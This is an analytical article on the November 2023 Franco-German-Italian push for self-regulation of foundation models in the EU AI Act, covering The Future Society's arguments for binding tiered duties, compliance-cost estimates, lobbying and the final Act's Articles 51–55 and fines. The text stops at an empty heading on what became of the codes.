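# Felicity Reddel, The Future Society and the Case Against Self-Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act

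## What France, Germany and Italy proposed, and why

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the European Union's AI Act should rely on codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first. Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted binding duties on the developers of these models instead. Felicity Reddel led its Reflection Group on General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models.

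### From regulating uses to regulating models

The AI Act began as the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), a draft law that regulated AI according to how people use it. The draft banned certain practices and set requirements for "high-risk" systems and transparency rules for systems that interact with people. Most other AI would have faced few rules or none. The draft contained nothing on foundation models.

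The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, gradually filled that gap. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, traces the changes under successive presidencies. Slovenia added an article that kept general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone put it to a regulated use. France, which later led the opposition, then proposed extending the Act by placing certain duties on general-purpose AI that could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements.

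OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the European Parliament was still working out its position. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading its work on the AI Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament then moved to a separate set of duties for foundation models, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels.

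A new Article 28b, in the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, set out those duties for every provider of a foundation model, meaning the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Providers would have had to comply before releasing a model, even one they gave away under an open-source licence. They had to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They also had to check their data for bias, test the model throughout development, write documentation for the firms building on it, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that an AI system had produced the content, put safeguards in place against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in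 the training data. Members passed the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

The law then went into trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a compromise through a tiered approach, under which more capable or riskier models carry more duties. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by an association of AI companies, describes the version under discussion in October. All foundation models would have had to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, which the presidency wanted to define by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), would have faced additional requirements, including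 tests by outside experts. General-purpose systems with many business or private users would also have faced further rules.

DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reported that the negotiators seemed close to a deal on tiers after the trilogue of 24 October. Spain followed with a draft text on 5 November and a plan for supervision two days later. Under that plan, as summarised in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of the duties on foundation models, and could demand access to a model to do so.

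The talks broke down on Friday 10 November. France, Germany and Italy had turned against the approach, and Parliament's representatives walked out because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP in *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at best.

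### What the joint paper contained

The three governments circulated their alternative eight days later, on Saturday 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. It was a "non-paper", an informal document that sets out a negotiating position without binding anyone. In this document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of legal duties on foundation models.

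The mandatory part was narrow. Developers would have had to make available a model card for each foundation model, summarizing what the model does, how it was tested and its limits. The governments suggested that the cards could include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, known limitations, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They wanted the cards to reflect "best practices within the developers community", which would have let the industry set much of the standard. A developer whose testers found a serious flaw would have had to disclose something about it, but the passage on model cards did not require the developer to fix it.

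Everything else in the codes was looser. They "could" follow two voluntary models. One was the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions, from risk testing to watermarking. The other was an article in the draft Act on codes of conduct for AI that is not high-risk; in a later wording, the European Union's *Article 69* has authorities "encourage and facilitate" such codes. It is less certain how far a developer could have stayed outside the scheme. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relied on Reuters, described commitments that would bind only the companies that signed up. But the text of 18 November contains no signing-up step and requires a card for every foundation model.

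The three governments wrote that an AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check whether developers applied the model cards. Companies would have had an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would have published any suspected violation. Bad publicity would therefore have been the only immediate consequence of a breach.

The governments proposed no penalties at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, a penalty system "could" follow if developers had repeatedly broken the code, others had reported the breaches and the developers had still not corrected them. An analysis and an impact assessment would have to come first. The clause covered only breaches of the transparency requirements, although the codes were also supposed to secure models against abuse. The governments also rejected the Spanish compromise, opposing "a two-tier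 approach for foundation models".

Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, illustrated the effect with OpenAI's products. The Act would have covered the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. For GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to provide a model card and meet any other requirements in the code. ChatGPT would have been subject at least to the Act's transparency rules for systems that interact with people. A company that used GPT-4 to sort job applications would have faced much heavier requirements, since employment was one of the Act's high-risk areas. Article 28b would instead have required OpenAI to test and document GPT-4 before anyone built on it.

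Parliament reacted badly to the proposal, which one of its officials called "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

### The reasons behind it

The governments mainly argued that risk arises when someone applies AI, so the law should regulate applications. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, tied this to industrial ambition. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* quotes his remark to Reuters that Europe had "to regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to play in the top league.

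Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris start-up Mistral AI, made the same point more sharply. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. Mensch argued that although people can write malware in the programming language C, the law bans the malware rather than regulating C. He considered a foundation model a more abstract way to program a computer and saw nothing in its behaviour that called for a new kind of law.

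This argument fits poorly with the G7 code that the three governments, all G7 members, proposed as a template. The G7 asks developers to test, before they release a system, whether it makes chemical or biological weapons easier to build, helps with cyberattacks, or could copy itself or train other models. A developer can look for these dangers before any customer has chosen a use. By pointing to the code, the governments accepted that some risks are worth examining in the model itself, though they resisted a legal duty to examine them.

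They objected to "un-tested norms" as premature. In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure how capable or dangerous a foundation model was, and training compute, the leading candidate, had obvious weaknesses. Google pointed out in an October position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, that more compute goes with more capability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and that small models such as Mistral 7B were already performing better than their size suggested. Google also noted that two models with equal compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer screens the data and keeps testing. The European AI Forum added that legislators would have to keep updating any fixed compute threshold and that developers could easily get round it.

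The governments proposed relying on G7 principles and European technical standards, which experts can revise without reopening a law. They described self-regulation as something to build on "in the meantime", which implied a first stage, but they did not commit to a second. The objection that fixed rules become outdated is strong against a compute threshold. It is weaker against Article 28b, which had no such threshold and required providers to take account of the state of the art, including standards and benchmarks as these developed.

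The argument from cost is weaker against tiered rules, which would have removed much of the burden on small providers such as Mistral. Mistral had around twenty employees in 2023, and Article 28b would have given it the same duties as Google. VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* reported that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined Mistral, said in October 2023 that the Act, depending on its final shape, "could kill Mistral". An open letter from 150 European companies, which O helped to initiate, warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". With tiers, The Future Society estimated, about ten providers would fall into the strictest category, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

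The three governments also rejected tiered rules because, according to The Decoder, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big, mostly American ones. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but it also implies that customers would value a regulated model, which suggests that compliance could benefit providers as well as cost them money.

### Who pressed for it, and where they differed

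France and Germany openly argued in the negotiations that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown developers such as Mistral, IAPP reported. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said that if Europe had the best regulation but no European companies, "we haven't won much".

The companies had good access to the decision-makers. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer of language models, had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and its founder Jonas Andrulis attended a cabinet retreat in August. O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, later told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale under oath that he had co-founded Mistral. He and Mensch also sat on the French government's committee on generative AI. As a minister, O had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant a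 different framework from that of the United States.

Their demands differed, and several went further than the joint paper. Mistral wanted no new rules for models as such. Aleph Alpha made a similar case in lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, but its public position was more accommodating. In a statement issued on 24 October with the European AI Forum and two other companies, it said it opposed only the Spanish version of tiers, not tiers in principle. It accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further obligations. Developers that kept their models closed would also have faced external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. The joint paper, which Germany signed less than four weeks later, included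 no such requirement.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, backed the three governments' focus on applications in a statement of 30 November. But it also asked for a defined list of minimum requirements for developers, because most of the businesses affected build on other companies' models and cannot assess their legal risk without proper documentation. The association added that a lack of documentation would favour the largest developers, who can afford to promise customers compensation if something goes wrong. Six technology associations made a related request in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They opposed a special class of "high impact" models and new copyright duties, but wanted the Act to create a formal way for developers to pass information to the firms that deploy their models.

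Google was closer to the three governments on method. It wanted the Commission to draw up a code of practice with industry for the most advanced models, and it opposed compulsory testing by outsiders. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. In its paper, however, Google asked them to drop the tier for widely used general-purpose systems, and accepted an additional tier if necessary, provided that performance tests rather than compute decided which models belonged in it. Microsoft, in a position paper of 13 October, asked the legislators to regulate only the most capable models. That would still have been a tiered approach, with no rules for the lower tier, whereas the three governments ruled out tiers altogether in their joint paper.

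A *Joint letter from European industry players* to the negotiators contains several sentences that match the Google paper almost word for word, including the claim that performance tests give "the closest approximation of risk". The overlap suggests a shared source, but it does not show who drafted the letter or how the signatories came to sign it.

Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". The meetings are on record and the governments' position resembles what the companies asked for, but ministers who already wanted a national AI industry would have needed little persuading. A more serious suspicion arose after Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in February 2024, namely that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations,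 and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. The suspicion rested on the timing and on the impression of people close to the talks that the big American companies had lobbied less towards the end.

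## The case Reddel and The Future Society made for binding rules

The Future Society set out its case for binding rules on 27 September 2023, more than seven weeks before the three governments circulated the joint paper. In December it added an estimate of what such rules would cost developers. The organisation's allies emphasised the direct argument against codes of conduct.

### Reddel's role

According to her speaker's profile at CPDP, a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, Felicity Reddel took a bachelor's degree in AI and worked on deep learning as an intern at the software company Adobe. She then took a master's degree in engineering and policy analysis and spent time at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior. At The Future Society, she led the Reflection Group and researched how authorities would enforce the AI Act. She also researched the planned AI Office, the Commission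 body that now supervises general-purpose models. She then joined the foresight team of the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a Belgian think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations.

Reddel does not appear to have commented publicly on the joint paper in November or December 2023. She probably influenced The Future Society's thinking, given her position, but the organisation lists Nick Moës and Frank Ryan as the team for its September blueprint, and its December memo has no named author. The arguments in both are therefore The Future Society's, and there is no evidence of which ones she shaped.

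Max Reddel, who has also worked on AI policy at ICFG, is a different person from Felicity Reddel. He joined ICFG in November 2022 and later became head of its advanced AI programme, according to *Announcing*, the Centre for Future Generations' notice of his appointment. The centre has since decided to turn the programme into an independent foundation, Arq, under his leadership.

### The September blueprint

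The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) drew on two years of research into general-purpose AI (GPAI), the final Act's term for roughly what negotiators were then calling foundation models. The organisation identified seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, ranging from generalisation (how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training) to misuse and the concentration of power. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can test for some of these problems in its own product, but it can do nothing about the concentration of power among the developers.

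The Future Society also objected to the vocabulary of the debate. Most definitions, it found, mixed up generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI, although hundreds of companies sell generative products without having trained a large model. A law that treated them all alike would place the same duties on a start-up with a writing assistant as on the developer of the model underneath it. The blueprint therefore separated models from the systems that companies build on them, and proposed three tiers:

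| Tier | Providers in September 2023 | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Type-II GPAI models (the cutting edge) | about 10 | the full list |
| Type-I GPAI models | about 14, of which 6 also had Type-II models | part of the list |
| Generative AI systems | more than 400 | a smaller part |

The Future Society sorted models by generality, meaning the range of tasks they can perform, whereas the Spanish presidency also considered how many users a system had. The Future Society held that generality predicts "quite well" how risky a model is. A developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with a very general model, so its risk has to be judged by its breadth instead of by a known use.

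Regulators had no standard measure of generality in 2023. The blueprint proposed using training compute until a better measure became available. Developers know how much compute they use, and because it is one of their largest costs, they can predict the amount before training starts. A regulator could therefore know which tier a model would fall into before it was trained, without waiting to test the finished model.

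Industry groups attacked this part of the plan hardest. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google warned of overlapping layers of obligations and of tiers based on unclear concepts. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, objected more broadly in a joint letter published on 23 November that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". The blueprint's separation of models from systems partly addresses Google's concerns. The objection about measurement is harder to answer, because compute can serve as a proxy for generality only if the two are correlated, and generality matters only if it is correlated with risk.

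Independent support for the approach was more cautious. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, also proposed selecting models by facts known before release, such as the data sources, the computing resources and the money invested, but it presumed only that these facts "correlate somewhat" with a model's future importance. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* has since proposed measuring generality directly, by scoring a model in four areas (attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning) and combining the results into a single number. Such a score could eventually replace compute as the measure of generality, but it would not show how closely generality tracks risk.

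The blueprint used provider counts to answer the charge that binding rules would overburden small firms. Six of the roughly fourteen Type-I providers also had Type-II models, so the two model tiers together contained about eighteen organisations. Even if all eighteen also sold generative AI systems, more than 380 companies would have faced only the lightest duties. The bottom tier had about forty providers for each one in the top tier.

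This answer works for a tiered law but not for Article 28b. The counts also describe a single moment, and a European start-up hoping to compete with OpenAI would expect to reach the top tier. Mistral had reason to worry about the duties it would face if it succeeded, even if it had few in 2023. To answer that worry, The Future Society had to show that a company able to build a cutting-edge model could also afford to comply.

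### What compliance would cost

In December 2023, shortly before the final trilogue, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* compared its estimates of what a developer must invest to build a model and what complying with Article 28b would add. The organisation chose Article 28b because it was the most demanding version of the rules under consideration, so the result would serve as an upper bound. The analysis gave compliance costs as shares of the investment; the euro totals for compliance below are sums of its component costs.

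| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | €457 million | about €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For a model at 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest cost was internal evaluation, at €362,500. This would pay for five additional full-time staff, including two red-teaming specialists, for three months at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society assumed that every tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. It put documentation and a quality management system at a flat €360,000, adapted from the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems.

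External evaluation was the cheapest item, at about €101,000. The estimate covered ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, the evaluator's fees, the time of the developer's staff, and repeat evaluations for models that failed. The Future Society assumed that one in ten models at 10²⁴ FLOP would need a second evaluation, rising to nine in ten at 10²⁶ FLOP, where each evaluation would take three months instead of one.

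The estimated compliance costs look reasonable. They assume San Francisco salaries, which are probably higher than a European developer would pay. The investment figures are more open to challenge. The Future Society added €41 million in staff costs to models of every size, based on half of OpenAI's staff bill for 2022. This accounts for two thirds of the whole investment at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company of Mistral's size would have spent far less. Without any staff costs, compliance at that level rises from 1.34 to about 4 per cent of the investment. The estimate also charges the full price of the chips to one model, although a developer can reuse them for the next or rent computing power instead. The Future Society defended this choice by arguing that raising the capital is the real obstacle for frontier developers.

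The memo covers the costs of evaluations, paperwork and quality management, but not the revenue a developer loses if a failed evaluation delays a release. The Future Society also left out much of the work of making models safer because developers already did it, for instance when they trained models to avoid harmful speech. Even so, the missing costs would have to be very large to make compliance a serious obstacle for a company spending tens of millions of euros on a model.

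Compliance costs hardly change with the size of the model, so they take up a larger share of spending on models below 10²⁴ FLOP, which are cheaper to develop. For a developer that spent €2 million on a model, the €360,000 for documentation and quality management alone would equal 18 per cent of that sum. The memo gives no estimates for models below this threshold, and it assumes a law with compute thresholds. Its numbers therefore support strict duties for large models, but they also give small developers good reason to oppose an Article 28b without tiers.

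The threshold was still in dispute, with proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁶, the rules would have applied to no existing model. The Future Society favoured 10²⁴, which by its count covered ten models from six private companies (Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI) but none from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. For models at that level, it recommended stricter binding duties than those under negotiation and expressed "great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from what the memo elsewhere calls "back-of-the-envelope calculations".

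### The argument against codes of conduct

Rules that cost little may still be unnecessary. Opponents of the joint paper argued that the law should place duties on developers and that a code of conduct would not be enough. They relied on claims about who can fix a model, who pays if its developer does not, and what companies do under pressure from competitors. The Future Society itself stated only some of these claims.

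The claim about fixing models appears most clearly in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, an unsigned article that the Centre for Future Generations (ICFG) published in response to the joint paper. ICFG compared a foundation model to the blueprint of a building. It wrote that regulating applications alone was like inspecting the rooms and ignoring the design, and could not fully prevent harm if the design was flawed. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 can test the tool for bias and filter the results, but it cannot examine OpenAI's training data or retrain the model.

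The Future Society also argued in its blueprint that models pose challenges of their own, and that the most general models pose the most severe ones. In the December memo, it reported a concern it attributed to others, that companies may hesitate to build on a model if nobody can guarantee that it behaves predictably. Both points support testing the model itself. The building comparison is strongest for closed models, which only the developer can alter. A downstream company can retrain an open model and correct some flaws itself. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, accordingly treats companies that fine-tune a model as separate from those that provide it, integrate it into products or deploy it.

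If the developer has no legal duty to find and fix flaws, the responsibility falls on the businesses that use the model. ICFG called it paradoxical that the law would regulate everyday uses and smaller businesses while a handful of large companies regulated themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, added in *Protect the EU AI Act* that responsibility would pass to firms that inevitably know less about a model's capabilities and risks than the developer does. The idea was older than the joint paper. The Mozilla Foundation had announced a brief by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations, who urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers. Another 57 people and institutions signed the brief.

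Both camps said they were protecting small companies. AI4People, an AI ethics initiative, cited the European Digital SME Alliance in *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). The alliance has 45,000 member businesses and wanted the law to cover foundation models, but ICFG wrote that "over 45,000 digital SMEs" supported the step, as if each member had endorsed it. ICFG also wrongly described Article 28b as a tiered approach with more scrutiny for larger models. Small companies that wanted protection from flaws in other companies' models had a reason to support Article 28b, but those that trained their own models would have had to comply with it in full.

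DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Act to address the problem by letting companies share information and allocate responsibilities among themselves. Two large companies could probably negotiate a fair division, but a start-up that buys access to a model from Google or OpenAI has little power to demand one. A statutory duty would give the start-up protection that it could not obtain by contract.

Almost all the objections to voluntary commitments came from The Future Society's allies. ICFG argued that instability like that at OpenAI in November 2023, when the company dismissed and then rehired key figures within days, can intensify the race between developers and lead them to put speed before safety. The Future of Life Institute expected companies to interpret codes selectively and keep to the rules they liked. In an opinion piece for Euronews (2023), a critic of the joint paper asked how a rule could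 be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and noted that evidence of harm from GPT-2 and GPT-3 was already accumulating in 2021. The Future Society's memo dealt with self-regulation in a footnote, as one of the "far less constraining" options that it had left out of its calculation.

The claim about competition was a prediction in November 2023. The OpenAI crisis showed how quickly control of a leading developer could come into doubt, but ICFG did not identify a safety commitment that OpenAI had abandoned as a result. The critics also did not address the joint paper's provision for possible later penalties. Their objection still had merit, because a developer could release several generations of models before any penalties applied.

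### The letters of late November

On 29 November, a group of researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations that supported binding rules wrote to the negotiators to back the Spanish presidency's approach. Akin Gump reported that "high-impact" models would have undergone adversarial evaluations under this approach. The group asked legislators to focus on developers' responsibilities, support smaller businesses and resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023).

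In an extract in the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023), the letter's signatories responded to the idea of relying on international codes. They listed as "non-regulatory efforts" the G7 code, which the joint paper had offered as a template, the British and American AI safety institutes, and the White House's executive order on AI. They wrote that Europe was in a unique position to add a law it could enforce. The signatories also presented the Spanish text as a refinement of Parliament's cross-party position, which made it easier for supporters of Article 28b to accept tiers.

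The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, signed the letter. The Future Society's preference for tiered duties matched the letter's aims, but neither published account mentions The Future Society, so it is unclear whether it signed the letter or helped to organise it.

Three days earlier, the AI4People Institute had sent a separate letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. The Future Society cited it in its December memo among the voices against exempting general-purpose models. Euronews (2023) reported the institute's warning that the three governments' support for self-regulation was delaying the Act. On the same day, AI4People accused the governments of representing "non-European interests", a charge that ignored how hard the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules.

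The institutions were still far from agreement when Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reviewed their positions on 1 December. The Commission had proposed two tiers, but the member states remained divided. The final trilogue was due to begin on 6 December.

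## How the December 2023 agreement settled the dispute

The European Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, one day after the joint paper. The compromise kept the tiers that France, Germany and Italy had rejected, but with lighter duties. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and used "general-purpose AI system" for what companies build on such models. Every provider would have had to document its models in model cards. Providers of models posing a "systemic risk", the Commission's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, would have had further duties. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, noted that the text did not mention sanctions.

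The compromise also introduced codes of practice, which DLA Piper described as a response to the joint paper. Unlike the codes of conduct in that paper, a code of practice describes one way to meet an existing legal duty.

### From deadlock to deal

On 21 November, negotiators from the three institutions discussed the Commission's text and made it the new basis for the talks, though they did not agree on it. Three days later, Parliament's team set out its conditions in a working document. According to DLA Piper, the team could accept codes of practice if they came on top of transparency requirements for all foundation models, and if smaller companies, civil society and academics drafted them. Parliament also wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress. The Spanish presidency said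 at the meeting that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a text that went well beyond them. This note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), promised "only very limited obligations", but it would have required every provider to evaluate and document its models, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data and make AI-generated content detectable. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have had to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. The presidency presumed that a model had systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP or at least 10,000 registered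 business users in the EU had access to it.

The note contained some concessions to the three governments. A footnote included plans for a recital on model cards. Companies that did not follow an approved code could have cited other "self- or co-regulatory instruments" as proof of compliance, and the G7 code might have qualified.

The ambassadors were due to discuss the note on Friday 1 December. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach that week, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. But negotiators were under time pressure to reach a deal. Spain's presidency ended in December, Parliament faced elections in June, and Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline at around February. The final trilogue opened on 6 December and involved 37 hours of negotiation, according to *The European AI Act is here!*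 (2023), a statement by Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. It ended late on 8 December with a provisional agreement on two tiers of binding duties.

Genna (2024) reports in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that some governments remained unhappy with the rules for foundation models and discussed reopening the negotiations. He does not name them, though he mentions that France in particular had feared regulation would hold back European models. Four member states can be enough to block a law in the Council, so the three governments behind the joint paper would have needed only one ally, but no blocking group emerged. The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, unanimously according to CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May (European Sources Online).

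### The duties in the final Act

The Act covers a broad class of models. According to a recital quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, are general enough to be covered.

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, places four main duties on providers of GPAI models:

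- They must keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright holders to opt out of data mining.
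- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model and if they publish its parameters. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. In November, the presidency had asked the ambassadors whether they could accept exempting open-source models without systemic risk from all of the Act's requirements.

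Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Genna, these providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Spanish plan of October had required outside experts to test the most capable models, but the Act does not specify who does the testing.

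| | Joint paper, 18 November | Presidency text, 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | model card for every model | every model | every model, with an open-source exception |
| Duty to evaluate | none | every model | models with systemic risk |
| Upper tier | none | over 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 business users, or by decision | over 10²⁵ FLOP, or by decision |
| Codes | replace legal duties | presumption of compliance once approved | one way to show compliance |

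The final Act is stricter than the presidency's November text on the most capable models and lighter on the rest. The compute threshold fell by a factor of ten, and providers below it no longer have a general duty to evaluate their models. Article 53 requires them to document their testing but does not specify how much they must do.

Early accounts of the December deal also differ from the final law. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* listed reporting on energy consumption among the duties for the upper tier, but Article 55 does not include it. It also reported that content from general-purpose AI would need labels. The final law puts that requirement in Article 50, which covers providers of AI systems that generate synthetic content, rather than in the chapter on models. The figure of 10,000 business users remained only as one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates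 a model.

### How the compute threshold works

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. The estimate suits models that use all their parameters for every token.

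Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

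According to the Center for AI Safety, only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were over the compute threshold at the time of the deal. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, used outside estimates of compute to count eight models from seven developers over it by 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force. They included Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is close in size to the larger example above. By those estimates, Mistral had reached the strictest tier a year before the duties applied, which supports its worry about the rules it would face if it succeeded.

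Compute remains the rough measure that Google had criticised in October, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the provisional deal, warned that a fixed threshold would become less accurate over time. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of criteria such as its data, test results or number of users.

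This flexibility makes the rules harder to predict. Genna objects that the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, is close to a tautology. He thinks the Commission could use its discretion over which models to designate to conduct industrial policy. The three governments had warned against "un-tested norms", and this part of the agreement still gave them grounds for that complaint.

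Article 52 lets a provider contest its model's classification. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

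The procedure differs for a model that the Commission has designated on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Fines and start dates

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, broke the Act's rules, withheld or falsified information, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. The maximum is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for one with €100 million. Fines must be proportionate,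 but the fixed amount makes the maximum larger relative to turnover for small developers. In June 2023, Parliament had asked for a lower maximum of 2 per cent or €10 million, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

National authorities have no say over these fines, because the Commission alone supervises GPAI models. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, restates this. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, including through fines, followed on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

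The one-year gap resembles the observation period in the joint paper, but the legal duties already applied during that year, and the Act set the enforcement date in advance.

### What became of the codes

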